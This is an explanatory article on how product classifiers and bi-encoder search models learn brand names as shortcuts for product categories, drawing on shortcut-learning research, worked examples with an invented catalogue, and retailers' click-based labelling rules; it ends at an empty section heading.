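# Spurious correlations in retrieval and classification models: when a brand name stands in for a product category

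## What is a shortcut, and how can a brand name be one?

Online shops use machine-learning models to sort products into categories and match them to searches. The models learn from data such as product titles, descriptions, pictures and records of customers' clicks. Titles usually include the brand, and when a brand sells mostly one kind of product, its name often predicts the category. A model can come to rely on the name and then make mistakes on the brand's other products. Researchers treat this as a case of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that works in its training data but not beyond it.

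Suppose a model's training data contain the word "Samsung" almost only in the titles of phones, and someone then adds a Samsung refrigerator to the catalogue. If the model has tied the brand to phones, it may classify the refrigerator as a phone, or recommend a phone case to go with it, even though the title contains the word "refrigerator". Bansal, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used this example in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Text-Matching Recommendation Systems* to illustrate how a product recommender could go wrong, but they did not measure a model making this particular mistake.

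### Classifiers and bi-encoders

A classifier takes an input, such as a product title, scores each label on a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. In training, an algorithm compares these outputs with the correct labels over many examples and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the errors. Each example includes the correct label but doesn't identify which word in the title makes it correct.

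Search needs a different design, because a shopper can type anything and the catalogue may hold millions of items. A common choice is the bi-encoder, which embeds the query and the product separately and scores the pair by how close their embeddings are. An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder assigns to a text or an image so that similar items lie close together.

*Retail Product Search* (Sonagara, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the American retailer Target. The encoder receives each product as a string of fields, with the brand included explicitly alongside others such as the title, item type and category. The same encoder handles the shopper's query. The system then compares the two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Target computes the product embeddings in advance, so only the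 query needs encoding during a search.

Bi-encoders are designed this way to save computation. The alternative, a cross-encoder, reads both texts together and has to run once for every pair. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) estimates that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences with a cross-encoder takes about 50 million runs of the language model BERT, or 65 hours. The paper's bi-encoder took about five seconds. The drawback is that an embedding has to represent the whole product before anyone has typed a query, with the brand and the type of product mixed into the same list of numbers.

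Few shops train an encoder from scratch. Engineers usually start with a base model, already trained on large amounts of general text, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own task. Target fine-tuned a small public encoder on about 20 million query-product pairs from its customers' behaviour. The gain in accuracy can be large. Pandey (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive and Scalable Dense Retrieval for Content-Based Recommendation*, searched a catalogue of 826,402 fashion items, using customers' reviews as queries. The base model put the right item in the first ten results 42% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 66% of the time. However, the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on another kind of product.

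Fine-tuning for search usually relies on a contrastive loss. A loss is the number that training reduces, and a contrastive loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes non-matching pairs apart. Bansal and colleagues give a simple version. For a query q, an item d⁺ that matches it and an item d⁻ that does not,

loss = max(0, 1 + s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺)),

where s is the cosine similarity. If the match scores 0.7 and the non-match 0.4, the loss is 0.7, and training adjusts the model to widen the gap. Once the match leads by at least 1, the loss is zero and that example has no further effect. Many of the non-matching items are random and easy to tell apart from the match. A hard negative is a non-matching item that engineers choose because it resembles a match, as a Samsung phone might for the query "Samsung refrigerator". The formula contains nothing about why an item matches. Any feature that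 widens the gap will do, and the brand may be one.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

The title of the Samsung refrigerator contains a product cue, the word "refrigerator", which identifies the item. It also contains a brand cue, which is any part of the input that reveals the brand, such as the name, a model number, or a logo in a photograph.

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and a label that holds in the training data but cannot be relied on elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned and that uses a spurious correlation in place of the intended feature. The correlation is a fact about the data and the shortcut a fact about the model, a line that Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, also draw. It has a practical consequence. Counting listings and finding that nearly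 all of a brand's products are phones shows that a model could take a shortcut. Whether it does is a separate matter, and only a test of the model can settle it. (What makes a correlation "spurious" is itself in dispute, and Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found four working senses of the word among machine-learning researchers.)

Under this definition, a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines the term for cases where the same attribute occurs with more than one label, as when a brand sells both phones and refrigerators. Steinmann and colleagues object that this leaves out perfect correlations. Their version seems more useful for brands, because the name of a company that has only ever sold phones perfectly predicts "phone"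 until the company launches a refrigerator, and nothing in the earlier data would show that the link could break.

### An invented catalogue

Suppose a shop has 1,000 listings from two brands. Brand A sells mainly phones, and brand B sells mainly refrigerators. A classifier that has learned to use only the brand will label every A listing a phone and every B listing a refrigerator. This shortcut can go unnoticed because most of those labels are correct.

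| Group | Listings | Answer under the rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-A phones | 475 | phone | 100% |
| Brand-A refrigerators | 25 | phone | 0% |
| Brand-B refrigerators | 475 | refrigerator | 100% |
| Brand-B phones | 25 | refrigerator | 0% |
| All listings | 1,000 | | 95% |

Each of the first four rows is a group, meaning one combination of brand and category. The rule classifies 950 listings correctly, for an overall accuracy of 95%, but it gets every brand-A refrigerator and brand-B phone wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore 0%.

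The usual test of a model would not reveal this. Engineers set aside a random part of the data, train the model on the rest and measure its accuracy on the part they set aside. This is an in-distribution test, because the test data come from the same source as the training data. A random fifth of the catalogue would contain about 190 listings that fit the rule and about 10 that do not, so the score would again be near 95%. An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source. If each brand came to sell both products equally, with 250 listings in every group, the same rule would get 500 of 1,000 right, and 50% is no better than tossing a coin. If the two brands swapped stock, it would score 5%. The rule's accuracy is the share of listings in which a brand sells its usual product, so a score of 95% is very little evidence that the model can recognise a refrigerator.

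Suppose a second classifier uses only the product cue and gets 93% right in every group, missing the rest because some titles are vague. It scores two points lower than the brand rule on the in-distribution test but 43 points higher on the balanced catalogue. An engineer who chose between them on average in-distribution accuracy would wrongly pick the brand rule.

Trained models seldom follow a rule this pure, but measured results show the same gap. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed one on land. A standard image network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. It had labelled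 every training picture correctly, including those 56, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. The same thing happened in a text task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "never" were correlated with contradiction in the training data, and accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% on the worst group. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) states that a model that relies too heavily on a shortcut can be accurate on average and still do no better than random guessing where the correlation is missing.

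Worst-group accuracy can also miss a shortcut if the test data contains no exceptions to it. Without the 50 unusual listings, the brand rule would score 100% in both remaining groups of the invented catalogue. Someone has to find or create an exception, such as a brand-A refrigerator, before the measure can reveal the shortcut.

### A horse, some cows and an X-ray

The problem is older than computers. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission whose members included a vet and a circus manager found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions one at a time and found that Hans answered reliably only when the questioner knew the answer and Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he couldn't.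 People tensed slightly as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it, which was his cue to stop. His owner didn't know he was giving this cue.

Pfungst's method of removing one cue and leaving the rest alone applies directly to models. Critics have pointed out that he never managed to draw wrong answers from Hans on purpose by giving him false cues. This is easy to do with product data. In a brand swap, we change only the brand in an input and record whether the prediction changes.

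The standard example in image recognition is a cow. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs through a commercial image tagger. It labeled cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. They tested only a handful of pictures, so this example, like the Samsung refrigerator, is only an illustration.

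The measurements in the same work come from wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and so record nearly the same background every time. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from some cameras, then tested it on new pictures from those cameras and from others in the same region, with the same species. It mislabelled 19.06% of the pictures from the familiar cameras and 41.04% of those from the unfamiliar ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate for unfamiliar cameras was still more than twice as high. The background was probably only part of the problem, since lighting and camera type also vary from site to site.

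Later results for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, were also hard to interpret. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a test with pictures of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models did significantly worse on the unusual pictures. Yet *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that for some of these models the gap barely changed when a method separated the animal from its background. It stayed at around 10% in one model and 6% in another, so the background cannot be the only cause. Similarly, a brand's first refrigerator differs from its phones in far more than the category, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself prove that the brand caused it.

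Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) came closer to isolating the cause in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a study of chest X-rays from several hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored models by AUC, roughly the probability that a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random image without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two. At a third hospital, in Indiana, it reached 0.815.

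Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from the pneumonia model, to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images, and a strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. People often retell this as if the pneumonia model had recognised hospitals by the token, but the result proves only that a network can easily identify the hospital from an X-ray, not that the pneumonia model did so.

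Their better evidence comes from an experiment in which they controlled the strength of the correlation. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease therefore raised the network's score at the hospitals it was trained on but lowered it elsewhere. A brand shortcut should produce the same pattern, with brand in place of hospital and product category in place of disease. *RoentMod*, a more recent work on artificially altering chest X-rays, still counts such markers among the well-established causes of shortcut learning.

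*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together cases like these, which researchers had been studying under separate names such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". It gave the usual definition of a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Unlike an overfitted rule, which fits the training examples but fails on new data from the same source, a shortcut works on both.

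Their demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position. At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures marks shape as the intended rule, and people bring that expectation themselves. The intended rule is less obvious for brands, since a shop may have good reasons to want its model to take the word "Samsung" into account.

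## Is a link from brand to category an error or useful information?

A brand name often carries true information about a product. Some companies sell only one kind of product, and a few brand names have become everyday words for the product. *Towards a simplified ontology for better e-commerce search* (Kutiyanawala, Verma and Yan, 2018) notes that shoppers type "kleenex" when they want tissues and "q-tips" when they want cotton swabs. The brand name is the only clue to the product in those searches, so a search engine that discarded it could not tell what the shopper wanted.

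In designing search for Jet.com and Walmart, Kutiyanawala and colleagues gave brands a limited role. Their software labels each word of a query as a product, a brand or an attribute such as colour. The product determines which items appear, while the brand only moves matching items up the page. A search for a Samsung refrigerator therefore returns refrigerators of every make, with Samsung's at the top. A small set of brands also has a "default product". The software interprets "kleenex" as the brand Kleenex and the product tissues, and lists other makers' tissues lower down.

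Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that language models need default answers because people leave most of what they mean unsaid, and that a training set with every correlation balanced away could not teach those defaults. They would also like models to ask the user when there is too little context. Their example is the question "who is the president of the U.S.?" When they wrote, the sensible default was Joe Biden, but the answer is Donald Trump if the conversation is about 2019, and Jed Bartlet if it is about the first season of *The West Wing*. By the same reasoning, "Samsung" can reasonably suggest a phone when nothing else in a product title identifies the item. The link becomes an error when the model still predicts a phone even though the title contains the word "refrigerator".

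### When following the brand is the best choice

Even that can be the right decision, judged by the training data. In the invented catalogue, 95% of the 1,000 listings are the brand's usual product. Suppose each title also contains a product word, either "phone" or "refrigerator", which is right in 90% of titles, and that errors are equally common in every group. Errors in real titles are less regular, but a fixed error rate makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

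A cue that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1, and one that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds, called log-odds, are ln 19 = 2.94 for the brand and ln 9 = 2.20 for the word. Log-odds are convenient because separate pieces of evidence add up. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves the rule for two cues that are independent of each other once we know the label:

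log-odds(phone, given word and brand) = log-odds(phone, given word) + log-odds(phone, given brand) − log-odds(phone).

The last term keeps the overall share of phones from counting twice. Here it is zero, since half the listings are phones. For a brand-A listing with "refrigerator" in its title, the brand contributes 2.94 in favour of a phone and the word contributes 2.20 against. The odds that the item is a phone are therefore 19 to 9, a probability of 68%, which matches a direct count of the listings.

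| | Word right | Word wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brand right | 855 | 95 |
| Brand wrong | 45 | 5 |

The two cues conflict in 140 listings, and the brand is right in 95 of them. The best possible classifier for these data therefore follows the brand whenever the cues conflict, so its answers are always the same as the brand rule's. It gets the other 45 conflicting listings wrong, even though their titles name the product correctly. The product word only helps to show which answers are less reliable. An answer is 99.4% likely to be right when the cues agree but only 68% likely when they conflict, so a shop could at least have a person check the conflicting listings.

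If the brands then come to sell both products equally, the brand's log-odds fall to zero. A classifier that still follows the brand drops to 50% accuracy, while one that follows the word still scores 90%. Following the brand was optimal for the training data, so a sound training procedure can produce a classifier that does poorly on the new data. The word becomes the better guide as soon as fewer than 90% of listings fit the brand's usual product. At 70%, the old classifier scores 70%, while the word alone would give 90%.

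*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation with the same structure, with shape as the intended cue and colour as the unreliable one. As the agreement between colour and label in the training data rose from 50% to 98%, the model's accuracy on those data rose towards 99%. Its accuracy fell to 14% on data with the colour link reversed. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both the training data and the reversed data at every level of agreement.

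This argument holds only if the brand is the more reliable of the two cues. If the product word were right in 99% of titles, its log-odds would be ln 99 = 4.60, and the best classifier would follow the word. A model that still labelled brand-A refrigerators as phones would then be wrong even by the standard of its own training data. A shop can check which case applies by counting how often its titles name the product correctly.

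A brand name can still be useful after the brand's product range changes. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* argues for relearning what such a cue means instead of discarding it. In one of its experiments, a stable cue was right 75% of the time in every data set, while an unstable cue was right 95% and 70% of the time in two training sets but only 10% of the time in the test set. Ordinary training produced a model that scored 9.9% on the test, and a method that relied on the stable cue scored about 75%. The paper's own method scored 89.2%, close to the ceiling of 90%, by learning to predict the opposite of what the unstable cue indicated.

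It did this without any correct labels from the test set. The method uses the stable cue's predictions as provisional labels for the new data, learns from them how the unstable cue now behaves, and corrects for the known errors in those labels. In the invented catalogue, suppose phones have dropped to 20% of brand A's listings and risen to 80% of brand B's. The word "phone" would appear in 90% of brand A's phone titles and 10% of its refrigerator titles, or 26% of its titles overall. An engineer who knows the word's error rate can calculate the true share of phones, (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.20, without checking any products. The proof requires the word's errors to be independent of the brand within each category. Real catalogues may well break that condition, since companies write titles in their own styles. The method also did well on one artificial dataset that broke the condition, and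 the paper offers only tentative explanations for why.

### Competing definitions of "spurious"

A brand can predict the category very well and rightly outweigh a noisy product word, yet still cause failures later. Several published definitions of a spurious correlation don't handle this case well. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of shortcut features.

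*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. This definition fits brands badly, because in the invented catalogue the brand predicts the label better than the product word does. A cue that predicted nothing would not improve a model's predictions, and the survey itself says models rely on spurious attributes because these supply a strong predictive signal in the training data. Elsewhere it describes spurious features as ones whose link to the label tends to change when the data change, which suits brands much better.

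At the other extreme, *UNMASK* (2026) uses a definition that covers any attribute that shifts the probability of a label in the training data. If half of a shop's listings are phones, a brand whose listings are 51% phones qualifies, and so does the word "refrigerator". The definition is useful as a first filter, and *UNMASK* then tests which of these attributes a model relies on. A shop cannot use the definition to decide which correlations to worry about.

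*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core feature and a spurious one. The spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but only in training. The invented catalogue fits this definition exactly if brands come to sell both products equally. If brands still predicted the category 70% of the time, they would keep some of that extra information and no longer count as spurious, even though a classifier that followed them would lose 20 points of accuracy. The link between brand and category seems more likely to weaken than to break completely, so "less reliable than in training" is a more useful condition than "no information at all".

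Other definitions are based on causation. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adapts this to models by calling a feature spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) requires that a model's prediction stay the same when we change only the feature that should not matter. Swapping brands tests this requirement. If we replace "Samsung" with "LG" in a refrigerator's title, the product is still a refrigerator, so the prediction should not change.

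A human reader can often judge directly whether a correlation is causal. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, studied classifiers that label sentences as positive or negative. In film reviews, "spielberg" was strongly correlated with praise because many of Steven Spielberg's films got good reviews, but the name itself expresses no opinion. Their model gave "seagal", after the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, a larger weight than "failure". Wang and Culotta asked annotators whether, all else being equal, they would expect a word to be a determining factor in assigning the label. A correlation was genuine if the answer was yes and spurious if it was no. Two annotators agreed on about 96% of words. In the film reviews, they judged 90 of the strongly correlated words spurious and 174 genuine.

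Wang and Culotta then tried to predict these judgements automatically. For each sentence containing a word, their program looked for a sentence with similar surroundings but without that word, and checked whether the label differed. The program paired "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both were positive, which suggests that the name makes no difference. A classifier built on such comparisons predicted the annotators' judgements moderately well, with AUC scores between 0.66 and 0.82 across four datasets.

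Removing the spurious words raised the AUC by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews on sentences where the correlation was misleading, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg. On sentences where the correlation helped, removing the words lowered the AUC by about 20 points. Those sentences made up most of the data, so the overall score fell. Removing brand names from a product model could lower its overall score in the same way.

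The annotators' question gives different answers for different brands. Few people would call "Samsung" a determining factor in whether something is a phone, but most would probably say that "kleenex" determines that a shopper wants tissues. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, supply a way to describe the difference, with two probabilities that they borrow from the theory of causation:

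- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if we replaced the feature with something else that fits the context.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

One definition of a feature's spuriousness is one minus its probability of sufficiency, which makes nearly every feature in language spurious to some degree. Necessity distinguishes the features a model can ignore from those it has to use. A director's name in a review is low in both sufficiency and necessity, so a model can ignore it. The word "not" is insufficient to settle whether two sentences contradict each other, but removing it often changes the answer, so a model has to use it together with the other words.

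Replacing "Samsung" in the title of a refrigerator doesn't change the product's category, so a model that changes its prediction has made an error. If "kleenex" is replaced in a one-word search, the shopper no longer wants tissues, and the prediction should change. Even so, the word "kleenex" isn't enough to identify the category in every context, because someone who types "kleenex box cover" is looking for something else. Whoever runs a brand-swap test therefore has to decide beforehand what the right answer is.

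Joshi and colleagues also found that removing the two kinds of feature affects accuracy differently. They used a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and balanced the training data so that neither of two features was correlated with the answer. Then they erased each feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks they had added, made little difference to accuracy, but erasing word overlap between the two sentences, which matters in combination with other features, caused a large drop.

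### Is every single-word correlation an error?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the much stricter view that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive film review, because a competent reader knows that it can appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. With two labels, each word should therefore appear equally often with both, and they treat any detectable departure as an artifact of the data.

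Their statistical test measures the departure as

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p is the share of examples containing the word that have a given label, p₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information, and n is the number of examples with the word. In the invented catalogue, brand A appears in 500 listings, of which 95% are phones, so z is about 20. The word "phone" also appears in 500 titles and is right in 90% of them, which gives a z of about 18. Both values are far beyond anything chance would produce. The test flags the brand and the product word alike, and it would also flag a brand with 51% phones if the shop had 100,000 of its listings.

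Gardner and colleagues would accept that result, since they want to find out whether a machine understands language. They say outright that exploiting a word like "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify reviews accurately. A shop usually wants accurate classification too, with refrigerators in the refrigerator section, so a data standard that requires the word "refrigerator" to be uninformative would not help it much.

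Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that single-word correlations are not all alike. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so that in "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. A different group of reviewers might dislike pizza, but would be unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the review positive, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

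Eisenstein used a small artificial grammar to show that a word can correlate with a label without affecting it, and can affect the label without correlating with it. "Pizza" can predict the label even though changing it never changes the label. If "is" and "isn't" are equally common in positive and in negative reviews, "delicious" on its own predicts nothing, because "isn't delicious" appears as often as "is delicious". Yet replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" still reverses the label. A feature must therefore correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but correlation alone does not make it spurious. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define spuriousness usefully without knowledge of the task.

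Eisenstein's reply seems the better guide for product data, partly because how often words occur together varies from one dataset to the next, while their meanings are fairly stable. "Samsung" is like "pizza", and "refrigerator" is like "amazing". When a company starts selling refrigerators, its brand name becomes linked to a new category, but the word "refrigerator" keeps its meaning. That is a reason to trust the product word more than the brand, even where past data favour the brand. "Kleenex" is a harder case because years of everyday use have made the brand name a common word for tissues.

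Causal definitions are also limited, because a correlation can be dependable without a direct causal link. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict the tide from the brightness fairly well, even though brightness does not cause the tide. Similarly, a company's decisions about what to make affect both the brand name on the box and the product inside. A model can predict the category from the brand for as long as the company keeps making the same things.

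Bell and Wang examined 65 machine-learning papers and found that researchers called a correlation spurious when they judged it irrelevant to the task, unlikely to generalise, unlike what a human would use, or harmful. These standards can lead to different conclusions about a brand. "Samsung" is arguably irrelevant to what a refrigerator is, but a person skimming a list of titles might well use it, and it may generalise to next week's listings. If relying on it keeps a company's new products out of search results, the company and its customers could reasonably call it harmful. Bell and Wang also point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so requiring one to generalise means little until someone specifies which data it must hold for. A shop could specify next year's catalogue, for instance, or a category it plans to add.

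### The same brand name in two searches

Under all of these definitions, a feature is either good or bad for a task as a whole. Bansal and colleagues argue that this cannot work for matching products, because the same word can be spurious for one pair of texts and decisive for another.

A causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, was meant to explain why a fine-tuned recommender did worse than its base model on product categories missing from its training data. The graph splits a query X into a causal part X_c and a spurious part X_s, and a candidate item Z into Z_c and Z_s in the same way. Arrows run from X_c and Z_c to the relevance score R. X_s and Z_s have no arrows to R, but they predict relevance in the training data because they are correlated with the causal parts. For a Samsung phone, X_s would be "samsung" and X_c the rest of the title.

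When the shop adds Samsung refrigerators, "samsung" no longer reliably indicates a phone, and the correlation between X_s and X_c breaks. Bansal and colleagues assume that what makes two products relevant to each other does not change, so the probability of relevance given the full texts, P(R | X, Z), stays fixed while the mix of queries and items shifts. A model that estimated relevance from only the causal parts, P(R | X_c, Z_c), would still work on the new stock.

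It is hard to decide which words belong to X_s. When a shopper wants an accessory for a Samsung phone, the brand is no longer spurious, and Bansal and colleagues call it the semantic feature of the match. A case for another maker's phone probably won't fit. Whether a word belongs to X_c or X_s therefore depends on the item it is compared with, so the graph describes one pair of texts at a time and has no fixed list of words to ignore. Bansal and colleagues support this with examples but do not count how many matches depend on the brand. Even so, a single common type of purchase, such as phone cases, is enough to rule out a universal list.

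Methods developed for images tend to assume that a spurious feature, such as the background, is spurious in every picture and can vary independently of the object. Neither assumption holds for product titles. Some matches depend on the word "samsung", and the word appears alongside product names and codes that also reveal the brand. Deleting it would harm those matches and leave the other clues in place. Bansal and colleagues try only to stop any one word from gaining so much weight that the model neglects the others.

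Context-dependence is especially hard to handle with a bi-encoder. The product's embedding has to keep the brand in case a later accessory search depends on it, and the query's embedding has to determine how much the brand counts. That can work when the query states the need, as "case for Samsung phone" does. But in the recommender that Bansal and colleagues studied, the query is a product title. One shopper looking at a Samsung phone may want to compare it with other makers' phones, and another may want a case for it. The model receives the same title for both, so the text can't determine how much the brand should matter.

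## How do brands and categories become tied together in training data?

Retailers build training data mostly from their catalogues and their logs of what customers searched for, clicked and bought. Engineers at several large retailers have described how they turn these records into labels. They report that their catalogues are uneven, and they explain their labelling rules and how they choose non-matching items, but they don't report how many categories each brand sells in. We therefore have to infer how these rules affect the link between brands and categories.

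### Uneven catalogues

A small share of categories holds most of the products. *Large e-retailer image dataset for visual search and product classification* (2019) describes a catalogue in which 10% of the categories at the finest level contain 75% of the products, while the smallest 75% of categories contain only 10%. Krishnan and Amarthaluri (2019) report in *Large Scale Product Categorization using Structured and Unstructured Attributes* that Walmart had tens of millions of T-shirts but fewer than ten zithers.

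If a dataset has fewer than ten zithers, they come from at most nine brands, so a maker's name may be almost as good a clue to the product type as the word "zither". Krishnan and Amarthaluri repeated examples of rare types until each type had at least 200, so that training would not neglect them. With eight zithers, each would appear about 25 times, along with its maker's name. This repetition gives the type more weight without adding new brands.

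Walmart's classifier also received the brand directly, as part of a string of attributes. A shirt's string might include "color White" and "brand Rails". Adding these strings raised one network's accuracy from 89.45% to 92.15% across about 6,000 product types. Krishnan and Amarthaluri traced some of the largest gains to fields such as sleeve style and did not measure the brand's contribution. Some of the labels came from crowd workers, who saw a model's suggestions and were likely to choose a similar but wrong type if the right one was absent. If the model suggested "phone" for a phone maker's first small tablet, a worker might accept it, and the model's error would become a label.

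It is harder to find out how many brands sell only one kind of product. Ceker, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Using Brand Knowledge Bases and LLM Agents to Enhance E-commerce Retailers’ Catalog*, describe a method for correcting product entries at Amazon. They focus on brands whose products all share one product type, and treat brands with several types as an extension. This suggests that single-type brands are common enough to design for, but the paper gives no figure, and the researchers may have chosen this case because it is simpler.

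Open Icecat, a free catalogue of product data, has about a million entries from only 340 vendors, or roughly 3,000 each. A vendor with 3,000 products could sell one kind or fifty, so this doesn't settle the matter either. Web Data Commons, a project that collects data from public websites, trained classifiers on the catalogue's computers and electronics. They scored 0.98 to 0.99 on new Icecat entries but only 0.73 to 0.78 on offers from many other shops. (The measure is F1, which combines missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1.)

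That drop is poor evidence of a brand shortcut, even though it looks like a shortcut failing. The project included only offers for products that also appear in Icecat, so the brands were still selling the same kinds of product. A model that relied on brands should have done well wherever a shop's text named the brand. The shops' less consistent wording seems a likelier cause of the drop.

### How clicks become category labels

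Many shops use a query classifier to predict which categories a shopper wants. Labelling queries by hand for thousands of categories is expensive, so engineers usually take the labels from clicks. In *Search Intelligence*, Malik, Kobrosli and Maas (2017) did this for eBay's classified-advertisement sites. They added up 90 days of clicks for each query and labelled the query with the category that received the most.

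The query "2007 civic" names a Honda model without saying that it is a car. It received the label "cars & vehicles", the category that drew 98% of its clicks. "Mortgage" received the real-estate label, although that category drew less than half of its clicks. Each query received only one label, which does not record the category's share of the clicks.

Malik and colleagues' network agreed with 95.8% of the labels from a separate three-month period, but those labels came from the same rule as the training labels. If most people who type a brand name click on its phones, a model that always predicts "phone" is scored as fully correct for that query, even if other shoppers wanted a different product.

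Other retailers keep more than one label per query. At the hardware chain Home Depot, *APRF-Net* (Ahmadvand, Al Jadda and colleagues, 2021) kept every category with more than 5% of a query's clicks. At the Chinese retailer JD.com, *A Semi-supervised Multi-channel Graph Convolutional Network for Query Classification in E-commerce* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) ranked the categories by clicks and dropped the rest once the running total passed 95% of the query's clicks.

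Suppose 1,000 shoppers type "samsung" and then click on 800 phones, 120 televisions, 45 tablets and 35 refrigerators. The three rules give different labels:

| Rule | Labels for "samsung" |
|---|---|
| Category with the most clicks (eBay) | phones |
| Categories with more than 5% of clicks (Home Depot) | phones, televisions |
| Top categories until the total passes 95% (JD.com) | phones, televisions, tablets |

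None of them keeps refrigerators, although 35 people clicked on one. The cut-offs are meant to remove stray clicks, but a count alone isn't enough to distinguish a stray click from a minority interest. The rules are documented, but the clicks in this example are invented, and the rules' effect on real searches for a brand name alone is inferred.

Clicks can also help connect a query to a category it doesn't name. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Semi-supervised Scalable Unified Framework for E-commerce Query Classification*, give the example "Black 16pro", which refers to an Apple phone but contains no product word. Their text encoder gave the query and the label "mobile phone" a low similarity, so they added information from customers' clicks and purchases, and from a language model, to make the connection. In this case, the shop needs the learned link between a model number and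 a category.

A bare brand name may have no single correct category. *Improving E-commerce Search with Category-Aligned Retrieval* (2025) lists "simple human", a household-goods brand, among queries that are inherently ambiguous or problematic. Amazon's top category for it was Home & Kitchen. *KuaiSearch* (2026) is a dataset of real shop searches in which clicks and purchases were usually spread over more categories after short queries than after long ones. A brand name typed alone is usually a short query, so giving it a single category label probably discards more information than it would for a longer query.

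Rare queries tend to end up with one label. Ahmadvand and colleagues found an average of 3.3 categories for the most frequent queries and 1.0 for the rarest. At JD.com, the training queries for one task had 1.04 labels on average and the test queries had 1.91. The reason for this gap is unclear because two papers disagree about where the test labels came from. The 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues states that experts labelled the test queries, which would suggest that clicks miss nearly half of the relevant labels. The 2025 paper gives identical counts but attributes the test labels to clicks. A second JD.com task had an average of 1.52 labels per training query and 5.33 per test query, and neither paper mentions experts for that task. The test queries may have been more popular than the training queries.

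### How a missing label can perpetuate itself

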